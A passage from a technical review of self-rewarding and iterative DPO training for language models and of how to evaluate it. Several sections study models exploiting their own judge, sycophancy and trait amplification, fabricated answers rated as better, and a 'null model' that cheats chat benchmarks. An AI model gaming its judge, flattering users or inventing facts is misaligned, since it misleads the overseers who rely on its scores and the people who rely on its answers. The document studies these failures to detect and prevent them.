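The published examples raise doubts about the new labels. One prompt asks for a review of a recently bought piece of clothing. The "human" answer says that the writer cannot buy clothes, while the model's answer praises the fit of an invented blouse. Yang and colleagues present the invented review as the better answer. In another example, DNPO's model makes up the dimensions of a wooden wine box, while SPIN's replies that it doesn't know them. The "human" answers come from UltraChat, which the paper elsewhere cites as data generated by language models, so SPIN was learning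 to imitate another chatbot in this experiment.

### The model prompted as its own judge

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) uses the model being trained to judge its own responses. Developers first fine-tune the model on ordinary instructions and on examples of scoring answers. In each round, the model writes several responses to a prompt and scores each out of five using written criteria. Developers then train it with DPO, using the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

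Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, reran this method and SPIN on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o compared the results with a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, length-controlled win rate | 8.7% | 5.6% | 7.1% | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Self-Rewarding, length-controlled win rate | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
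| Self-Rewarding, ordinary win rate | 6.0% | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Self-Rewarding, average length | 1,324 | 1,567 | 1,789 | 1,865 | 1,882 |

Self-Rewarding more than doubled the win rate, and most of the gain came in the first two rounds. The rejected responses seem to help, because when the model only imitated its highest-rated answers, without DPO, its length-controlled win rate peaked at 9.6% and fell to 6.6% by the fourth round.

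Some of the improvement may come from GPT-4o. It scored the examples from which the model learned to judge, and Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,871 on which its ranking matched the original ratings. GPT-4o also judged the benchmark. The results also improved when the ratings used in training came from a better judge, a dedicated 13-billion-parameter model, instead of the model itself. Ratings from a 6-billion-parameter judge worked about as well as the model's own.

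### DPO's implicit reward

A model trained with DPO already contains a reward function, in the form of its implicit reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use this reward to label new samples in a method called DICE:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. The training code scores each response by its gain in log-probability from the previous policy to the current one, minus a penalty for length.
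3. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair.
4. DPO trains on a mixture of these pairs and the original preference data, with the current policy as the new reference.

The table compares DICE with two alternatives on AlpacaEval 2. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate at the start and after each of two rounds:

| Method | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| More DPO on the original pairs | 12.7%, 13.4%, 5.0% | 18.2%, 20.2%, 21.0% |
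| Model prompted as judge | 12.7%, 15.4%, 14.1% | 18.2%, 20.3%, 21.8% |
| DICE | 12.7%, 19.0%, 20.7% | 18.2%, 25.1%, 27.6% |

The prompted judge had no special training and gave whole-number scores from 0 to 5, so it could not separate responses of similar quality. DICE's score, the implicit reward, is continuous. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own responses, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data. This suggests that the policy is a relatively good judge of its own samples, but the original labels came from GPT-4, so part of the agreement may arise because GPT-4 and GPT-4o favour similar responses.

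The implicit reward adds no new preferences. Suppose that a round reached the exact optimum for this reward, without the length penalty or the original data. The new policy would be

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t \cdot \frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{t-1}}$$

which repeats the previous change in log-probability. If the original DPO training raised one response by 2 units relative to another, the first round would raise it by 2 more, and so would the second. After two rounds, the policy would equal the optimum of the original DPO with $\beta$ divided by three. Real DICE pushes harder, because it treats the top response of 16 as a certain winner, but it is still extrapolating from old labels. What it gains is practice on responses the policy actually writes, which may be why it did better than more training on the original pairs. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

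Extrapolation also magnifies the length bias in those labels. Without a penalty, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE searches for the penalty that brings this difference close to zero. The first-round results for Zephyr show how much the penalty matters, with average response lengths in brackets:

| Training data | No penalty | Selected penalty | Double the selected penalty |
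|---|---|---|---|
| Only new pairs | 13.3% (2,570) | 18.9% (2,109) | 14.4% (876) |
| Half original pairs | 15.9% (2,600) | 19.0% (1,848) | 14.9% (1,185) |

Replay, which mixes in the original data, added only 0.1 percentage points in this round with the selected penalty. It added 2.6 points without a penalty, perhaps because the original pairs were nearly balanced in length and diluted the bias. Over two rounds, an equal mixture did better than any other mixture Chen and colleagues tried. Replay also ensures that some labels do not depend on the current policy's judgment.

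### Log-probability as the reward

The simplest self-reward is the log-probability that the model gives to its own response. At the optimum of the usual KL-penalised objective, with the reference replaced each round, the policy becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them favours the largest. With $\beta = 1$, three answers develop as follows:

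| Round | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| 2 | 58% | 34% | 9% |
| 3 | 73% | 25% | 2% |

The result is the same whichever answer is correct, so this reward helps on questions where the model's most probable answer is usually right and does harm on other questions.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove guarantees for this reward. They define failure as a low probability for the model's own most likely response, $y^*$, and measure the starting model by its condition number $\kappa_0$, the average of $1/\pi_0(y^* \mid x)$ over prompts. A model that gives its top response a probability of 1% on every prompt has $\kappa_0 = 100$. After one round with $n$ pairs, there are cases where any method fails on a share of prompts of at least the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is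 the number of policies the model can represent. After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the top response has a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\right], \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The model can represent the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.
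- $\beta$ is at most of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$.
- The top response has a probability of at least $c$ for every prompt in every round.
- Its log-probability always exceeds the runner-up's by at least $\gamma$.

The error therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the term containing $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes the effect of a poor starting model.

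The bound supports a much weaker claim. The constant $c$ applies to every round, including the start, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. The second term in the bracket is therefore never larger than the first, and unlimited further rounds can at most halve the bound for one round. A starting model with little confidence has a small $c$, which permanently raises the first term.

The bound is also weak for ordinary text. If the top response has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 0.00003. With 10,000 pairs, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ is then 1.9 even before dividing by $\gamma\delta$. The bound is uninformative in this case because it limits a share of prompts, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

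The theorem's reward also differs from those used in the main self-rewarding systems. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* uses scores from a prompted judge, and DICE uses the gain over an earlier policy. A long or unusual answer can have a low log-probability but score highly under either. The theorem also assumes a squared loss on differences in log-probability instead of DPO's loss on labels. It fits a newer group of methods that reward confidence directly, and Fu and colleagues cite work in which such rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. Even for these methods, the guarantee covers only how confident the model becomes in its top answer, not whether that answer is correct.

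### Errors that reinforce themselves

When the policy is also the judge, a mistake can affect both its answers and its judgments. If a model rates confident answers too highly, training makes it write them more often, and the updated model then judges the next batch. Correcting labels based on the policy's own margins carries a similar risk, but self-judging has no original label to contradict the policy.

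CREAM, a method for consistency-regularised self-rewarding, compares the rewards from successive rounds and relies less on labels when those rewards disagree. Fu and colleagues say this kind of regularisation makes preference data more robust. The method resembles conservative DPO with an estimated flip rate. For example, if two successive versions of a model agree on 80% of comparisons, a developer might give the opposite label a weight of 20%.

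Agreement between rounds helps to detect random errors, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. Successive versions of a model share most of what they have learned, so a bias towards long answers would make them agree more. Comparing the model's verdicts after every round with a few hundred human labels kept out of training would reveal such a bias.

### Chosen and rejected responses that become alike

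As a self-rewarding model improves, even its worst responses become fairly good. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the training pairs and found that the gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size over the rounds of Self-Rewarding. The model's internal representations of the two also became more similar. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity, which earlier studies had observed after reinforcement learning.

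They then bound the direction of the DPO update. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations of the two responses,

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \le C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

for some constant $C$ that depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the two parts of the update cancel and the gradient vanishes. The proof assumes that each text corresponds to exactly one representation and that the gradient varies smoothly with it.

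In the experiment, the signal weakened but did not disappear, since the length-controlled win rate still rose by 2.4 points in the fourth round. Small gradients also matter less than the theorem implies, because optimisers such as Adam rescale them. The labels may be the bigger problem, because as the responses in each pair get closer in quality, more of the pairs are effectively ties with arbitrary labels.

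Temporal Self-Rewarding restores the contrast by taking responses from different versions of the model. Each round has two phases:

1. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven responses to every prompt, and the current model scores them all.
2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one, and the worst response from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
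4. The future model writes seven more responses. If the current model scores one of them above the chosen response, it takes that response's place.
5. DPO trains the current model on the improved pairs, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

Two rounds involve four DPO runs, the same number as four rounds of Self-Rewarding. On Llama-3.1-8B, they produced a length-controlled win rate of 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for Self-Rewarding, and an ordinary win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7%. (For the first round alone, the paper gives the length-controlled figure as 20.5% in one table and 24.1% in another.)

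Most of the benefit comes from the old rejected responses. Using them without the future model gave length-controlled win rates of 14.4%, 21.0%, 24.8% and 25.7% over four rounds. Adding the future model raised this measure by a further 2.2 points and the ordinary win rate by only 0.4 points.

Scores on tests with checkable answers also improved, but by less. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53.0% to 55.0% with Self-Rewarding and to 56.3% with the temporal version. On Llama-3.1-70B, the temporal version's ordinary win rate was less than one point higher than Self-Rewarding's. The method also did not stop responses from growing longer, as the 8B model's average length rose from 1,324 characters to 2,063.

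### Whether repeated training amplifies traits

Self-training might also strengthen habits that nobody meant to teach, such as flattery. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone, then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100 on 12 prompts. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

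With supervised training, traits mostly persisted or faded. When models trained on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. For chat responses, Roe and colleagues repeated the settings that had produced amplification, using new random seeds. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs when they reused the same first model, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained that model too. Where amplification occurred, the responses usually became less coherent, and some ended up as strings of emojis.

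DPO was the exception. In each cycle, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, and training continued from the latest model's weights. Mystical tone and superstitious optimism grew stronger across many settings. Misanthropy increased moderately and general misalignment very little. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the initial model's weights, this amplification almost disappeared.

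The identity that explained SPIN's first update also explains this difference, because responses sampled from the current policy contribute nothing to the average update at the start of a cycle. If training continues from the latest model, the chosen responses have no average effect at that point, and the rejected ones push the model away from the initial model's behaviour. Each cycle adds another push. If training restarts from the initial model, the rejected responses have no average effect instead, and the update is ordinary imitation of the predecessor, which was a poor amplifier in these experiments.

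Restarting may protect less in longer runs, because the identity holds only near the start and each cycle here was a single pass over 40 to 160 pairs. At DPO's optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, a restarted policy would differ from the initial model ten times as much in log-probability as the previous policy did. Roe and colleagues saw some amplification after a restart with a constant learning rate and a larger dataset, but it stopped after the second cycle.

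This exception is weak evidence about what self-judging models prefer, because no judge chose the responses. The setup always counted the newer model's response as the winner, to represent users who always favour the latest model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, both responses come from the current policy, so a trait grows only if the judge favours it. Temporal Self-Rewarding is closer to the risky design because it continues training from the latest weights and often pairs the latest model's responses with the initial model's. This pairing is meant to prevent vanishing gradients, but it could also amplify any trait that distinguishes the two models. The judge can still reject individual responses, and nobody has measured how traits change in that loop.

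The DPO experiments used one model with 4 billion parameters. They did not include sycophancy, which Roe and colleagues name as a natural candidate for amplification because users may reward it.

### The theory of curated loops

Theoretical work on self-training loops explains why selection matters. In each round, a generator produces several candidates, a person selects one, and the next generator trains on the selected outputs. The person's choices add new information every round. If one model trains alone and people select according to fixed preferences, its outputs converge towards those with the highest reward. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) starts from this 2024 result.

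Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the preferences follow the model. With many candidates per choice, the share of each output $x$ changes according to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{data}}(x) + \eta\,\frac{p_t(x)\,e^{\tau r_t(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{\tau r_t}\big]}$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of selected synthetic data, $p_{\text{data}}$ is a fixed distribution of real data, and $\tau$ sets how sharply users choose. The reward $r_t$ shifts towards the outputs the model has been producing. Without real data, the system can converge to any single output, and it converges to one that has a large enough early advantage.

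For example, suppose a model writes in a formal style 55% of the time and an informal one 45%, and users' preference for the formal style always equals the difference between the two shares. With $\tau = 1$ and only synthetic data, the formal share reaches 99% after five rounds. If half the data in each round comes from the original 55–45 mixture, the formal share settles at about 69%.

A model that judges itself resembles the case in which preferences follow the model immediately, so the theory supports replaying outside data, as DICE does. It doesn't establish how much outside data is enough in practice. Wei and colleagues' bound on the sensitivity of one training step guarantees a unique outcome for fixed preferences at $\tau = 1$ only if synthetic data make up less than about 0.7% of the total. This is a worst-case figure, and in the example above, a synthetic share of 50% was low enough.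 Their analysis also assumes that the model imitates the selected outputs instead of training with DPO.

These results are compatible with the finding that supervised self-training rarely amplifies traits. In the supervised experiments, nobody selected among the outputs, so each copy lost a little of the trait. Amplification needs a selection rule that consistently favours the trait, and a judge that changes with the policy can provide one.

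Loops that involve several models are harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues show that when two models train on each other's outputs, more human selection for one model can reduce that model's long-run alignment with its own users. Their convergence proof requires enough real data in every round and a loss that is strongly convex in the parameters. Neural network losses do not meet the convexity requirement.

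For a team with no outside judge for most of its data, the easiest precautions are to replay trusted pairs in every round, correct the self-reward for length and stop after two or three rounds. If an unwanted trait starts to grow, the team can restart from the initial weights and train briefly on the newest pairs. Human labels are most useful on prompts where the model's samples disagree, because its most common answer is least reliable there.

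## Checking whether the training helped

Stopping after two or three rounds is only a rule of thumb. A developer who tests each new model can use the results to decide when to stop and whether a new loss or correction was worth using. The test needs a baseline, a set of prompts and a judge, and a poor choice of any of these can make the model appear to improve when it hasn't.

### A baseline with equal tuning

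The usual baseline is ordinary DPO, and its results depend heavily on the learning rate and $\beta$. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a grid of these two settings on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting was 295 Elo points above the worst, equivalent to winning 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's improvement over the supervised model was only 176 points (73.3%), and the worst settings did worse than the supervised model. A new method can therefore beat DPO by a wide margin simply because the DPO baseline was not tuned.

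Settings that work well on one dataset often don't work well on another. For the two largest models, the setting that scored best on one preference dataset was the worst of nine on UltraFeedback. A $\beta$ copied from another paper therefore still needs tuning.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses, including DPO, IPO and SimPO, and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates in each main setup. After tuning, the other losses did about as well as DPO or worse. The experiments used ordinary preference data without added label flips, so they don't rule out an advantage for robust losses on noisy labels, but they make small gains over an untuned DPO hard to believe.

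A smaller search is often enough. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tried seven values of $\beta$ for its DPO baseline at one learning rate, then four more learning rates for each of the two best values, for a total of 15 runs. Most runs can also end early. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size.

The number of epochs matters too. Cho and colleagues trained every method for one epoch with the same learning rate and $\beta$. In Luo and colleagues' rerun without added label flips, a second epoch cut PLC-DPO's lead over DPO from 10.7 points to 3.8. Part of the published advantage may therefore come from undertraining DPO.

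All the runs should start from the same model and use the same prompts, labels and compute. If the new method samples extra responses or consults a judge, the baseline should get the same budget, perhaps as additional labelled pairs. Tuning and final testing need separate prompts.

### Why margins and accuracy are not enough

A rising margin shows that the policy is fitting the labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose one response in every pair is clearly better and 20% of the labels are wrong. A model that always prefers the better response matches only 80% of the training labels, so a model that matches all of them has memorised the errors.

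Clean held-out labels remove this problem, but they still apply to responses that the policy may never write. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) raises this objection to accuracy on offline pairs and cites earlier evidence that this accuracy has little correlation with win rate. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with 30% of labels flipped, a developer who chose a PLC-DPO model by accuracy on clean pairs would have kept the one whose answers the judge preferred less often. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 61.0% in the second epoch, while win rate rose from 32.6% to 54.0%.

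"Accuracy" also has two meanings. Reward accuracy counts a pair as correct if the margin is positive. Ranking accuracy, the subject of *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), counts it as correct only if the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The worked pair in the first section is correct by reward accuracy but not by ranking accuracy. A long chosen response can fail on ranking accuracy merely because each extra token lowers its probability.

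Validation loss is also flawed because it depends directly on $\beta$. With an identical policy, the same worked pair has a loss of 0.44 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.05 at $\beta = 0.5$. Mahadik and colleagues found that choosing the run with the lowest validation loss gave a model that was, on average, 62% of the way from the best to the worst on chat benchmarks. For the smallest model, this method selected the worst run. Comparing only runs with the same $\beta$ did not solve the problem.

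### How uncertain a win rate is

If $n$ prompts are a random sample and the observed win rate is $p$, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a win rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 11 percentage points with 80 prompts, 6.9 with 200, 3.5 with 805 and 2.2 with 2,000. A test needs about 780 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, and about 4,900 for a true win rate of 52%.

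Applied to some of the results that Cho and colleagues published for PLC-DPO against DPO, the formula gives these intervals:

| Model and benchmark | Judge | Prompts | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Vicuna | Reward model | 80 | 76.9% | 67.6–86.1% |
| 7B, Vicuna | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 61.3% | 50.6–71.9% |
| 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 200 | 56.8% | 49.9–63.6% |
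| 1.5B, Vicuna | Reward model | 80 | 66.9% | 56.6–77.2% |
| 1.5B, MT-Bench | Reward model | 80 | 42.5% | 31.7–53.3% |
| 1.5B, HH-RLHF | Reward model | 805 | 45.8% | 42.3–49.2% |

The smaller model's loss on MT-Bench could be chance, but its loss on HH-RLHF probably isn't. The 24-point gap between its results on Vicuna and MT-Bench is also too large to be explained by the small number of prompts. Whether PLC-DPO helps this model seems to depend on what users ask, which a single average doesn't show. The average also depends on which benchmarks are included. The ablations for this model used four benchmarks, selected because they showed the clearest trend, and the reported average on those was 59.0%. The average over all seven benchmarks is 54.2%.

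These intervals cover only the choice of prompts. Retraining with a different random seed can change the result by as much. Cho and colleagues trained DPO with three seeds and compared each model with the one from the first seed. On Vicuna, the average win rate was 41.3%. If the first model tied with itself at 50%, the other two must have averaged about 37%, a 13-point difference due only to the seed. The baseline was therefore a lucky DPO run, and PLC-DPO still averaged 66.3% against it.

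Three seeds are better than one, but they still leave a wide confidence interval. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, RW-DPO had a win rate of 55.1% when 30% of labels were flipped, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three runs. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 7 points either way, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. RW-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the original labels is more credible than this result alone would suggest, because results were similar at the other flip rates. Its 1.1-point lead over PLC-DPO is too small to distinguish from noise.

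### Changing the judge

The first two rows of the table describe the same 80 pairs of responses. Replacing the reward model with Claude as the judge lowered PLC-DPO's win rate by almost 16 points, so at least 13 of the 80 verdicts must have changed. ROPO's win rate fell further, from 71.9% to 55.0%. Neither judge is a gold standard, so a claim about the size of the gain has to name the judge.

Rankings can be more stable than win rates. PLC-DPO came first on Vicuna with either judge, but on AlpacaEval 2, with Claude as the judge, it led ROPO by only half a win in 200 comparisons. Mahadik and colleagues compared how a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge ranked nine DPO settings. The correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.90 for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but −0.27 for the smallest model, perhaps because its responses were too similar to tell apart. The researchers warn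 that two judges can agree because they share a bias.

The final judge should have had no part in labelling the training pairs, choosing the settings or selecting the checkpoint. A different model from the same family is only partly independent. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, for instance, so a GPT judge may favour models trained on that dataset. A reasonable arrangement is to use two judges from different developers, show the responses in random order, and have people compare a few hundred pairs without knowing which model wrote each response.

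### Length-controlled win rates and inflated scores

Length control, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced, estimates what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the benchmark fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the prompt, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form, the log-odds of a win on prompt $x$ are

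$$a + b\,\ell(x) + c(x)$$

where $a$ measures the model's strength relative to the baseline, $\ell(x)$ is a measure of the difference in length, and $c(x)$ adjusts for the prompt. The length-controlled win rate sets $\ell(x)$ to zero and averages the predictions over the prompts. For example, if a model wins 60% of the time on a prompt and its extra length adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the corrected figure is 48%.

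According to *RainbowPO*, length control raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. But the regression used for length control treats padding and useful detail alike, and it doesn't correct for bold text, flattery or a confident tone. It doesn't fully remove the effect of length either. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changed only the length requested in the prompt, and the same model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29%. Results are easier to interpret when they include the ordinary win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average response length.

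Deliberate manipulation can inflate benchmark scores much more. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce that exact response, but a policy trained against a judge for several rounds can drift towards whatever the judge overrates. Reading the highest-scoring responses is an easy way to notice this.

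Comparing many settings on the same prompts and reporting the best score overstates how good that setting is, even without any manipulation. If a developer tests 24 equally good settings on 80 prompts and picks the one with the highest win rate, the winner will appear about 11 points better than it is on average, assuming the errors are independent. Scoring the chosen setting again on fresh prompts removes this bias.

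### What injected flips can show

Many of the experiments in earlier sections flipped labels at random, which is a good way to test how well a method tolerates misclicks. Researchers can vary the amount of noise while keeping everything else the same, and because they know which labels they flipped, they can check whether the method finds them.

But annotation errors often depend on the content of the responses, and a method that tolerates random flips can fail on these. PLC-DPO's detection dropped to chance when Cho and colleagues flipped the labels on hard pairs. When Luo and colleagues tied a 40% flip rate to an irrelevant feature, no method found the right direction.

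Errors in the original labels also make the total error rate higher than the stated flip rate. If 16% of the original labels are wrong, randomly flipping 20% of all labels gives a total error rate of about 30%. Some methods in these tests also receive the exact rate of added flips, whereas nobody knows the exact error rate in real data.

The choice of opponent can make noise look beneficial. On the Nectar dataset, PLC-DPO's average win rate was 50.0% with the original labels, 56.5% with 20% flips and 72.3% with 30%. The win rate could rise without PLC-DPO improving, because its opponent at each flip rate was DPO trained on the same flipped labels, and DPO was getting worse. Comparing a method with a fixed opponent trained on the original labels shows how much quality the method preserves.

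A more realistic test corrupts the data in several ways, for example by flipping the labels of random pairs in one copy, hard pairs in another, and only pairs where the shorter response won in a third. A dataset with both crowd and expert labels for the same pairs is even better. Training one model on each set of labels and having experts judge both models' responses would measure the harm from real annotation errors.

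### What else to measure after each round

A judge's average score can rise while a quality it barely notices gets worse. These checks cover the most common problems:

| Quality | Simple check | Why the average can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The same questions with checkable answers after every round | Chat training by Lanchantin and colleagues nearly doubled a win rate while maths accuracy fell by 12 points |
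| Length | Average length for each kind of prompt | Self-Rewarding's answers grew 42% longer over four rounds as its win rate rose |
| Agreement with the user | Factual questions with no guess, a wrong guess and a right guess from the user | The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had done well in A/B tests |
| Diversity | Several samples for each prompt | The average scores one response at a time |
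| Other tasks | Benchmarks unrelated to the training data | The best settings for chat may not be the best for other skills |

The right guesses in the third row matter because a model could otherwise pass by contradicting everyone.

A model can become more accurate while its responses become less diverse. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems half the time. With eight attempts per problem, it solves nearly all of them at least once. After training, it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. Its average accuracy has risen from 50% to 60%, but extra attempts no longer help, and the next round of training has no correct responses to learn from for those 40 problems.

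The last row draws on work by Mahadik and colleagues, who tested the same models on four chat benchmarks and seven fixed ones covering areas such as mathematics, common sense and truthfulness. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for the fixed benchmarks was five times the best one for chat. The best settings also differed among the fixed benchmarks, so it is safer to check each score separately than to average them.

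Using the same questions each time makes small declines easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, a new checkpoint gets 30 wrong that the old one got right, and gets 15 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by only 3 points, but if the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

### When to stop or go back

It is best to set the rules before training, while nobody has a favourite checkpoint:

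1. Choose the development prompts, the judge and the largest acceptable drop on each of the other checks.
2. Save checkpoints regularly, and keep the starting model as a candidate.
3. Compare each checkpoint with the starting model and with the best checkpoint so far. The second comparison alone could miss a cycle like the rock-paper-scissors one.
4. Stop if two checkpoints in a row bring no clear gain, or if any other check falls below its limit and a repeat test confirms the drop.
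5. Return to the best checkpoint that passed every check, and test it once on new prompts.

The development set must be large enough to detect the smallest gain worth having. A set of 80 prompts is too small, because the fourth rule would then end almost any run.

The starting model is worth keeping as a candidate because training may not produce a better one. When Cho and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, whose responses are older and often weaker than the supervised model's own, every method eventually made the model worse. Only PLC-DPO's best checkpoint scored above the starting model on prompts like those in the training data. By that measure, keeping the starting model was the right choice for all the other methods.

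If performance declines, comparing the judges' scores can help identify what to change before trying again. If the training judge's score rises while an independent judge's falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. If both scores fall, the cause is more likely to be wrong labels or too high a learning rate.
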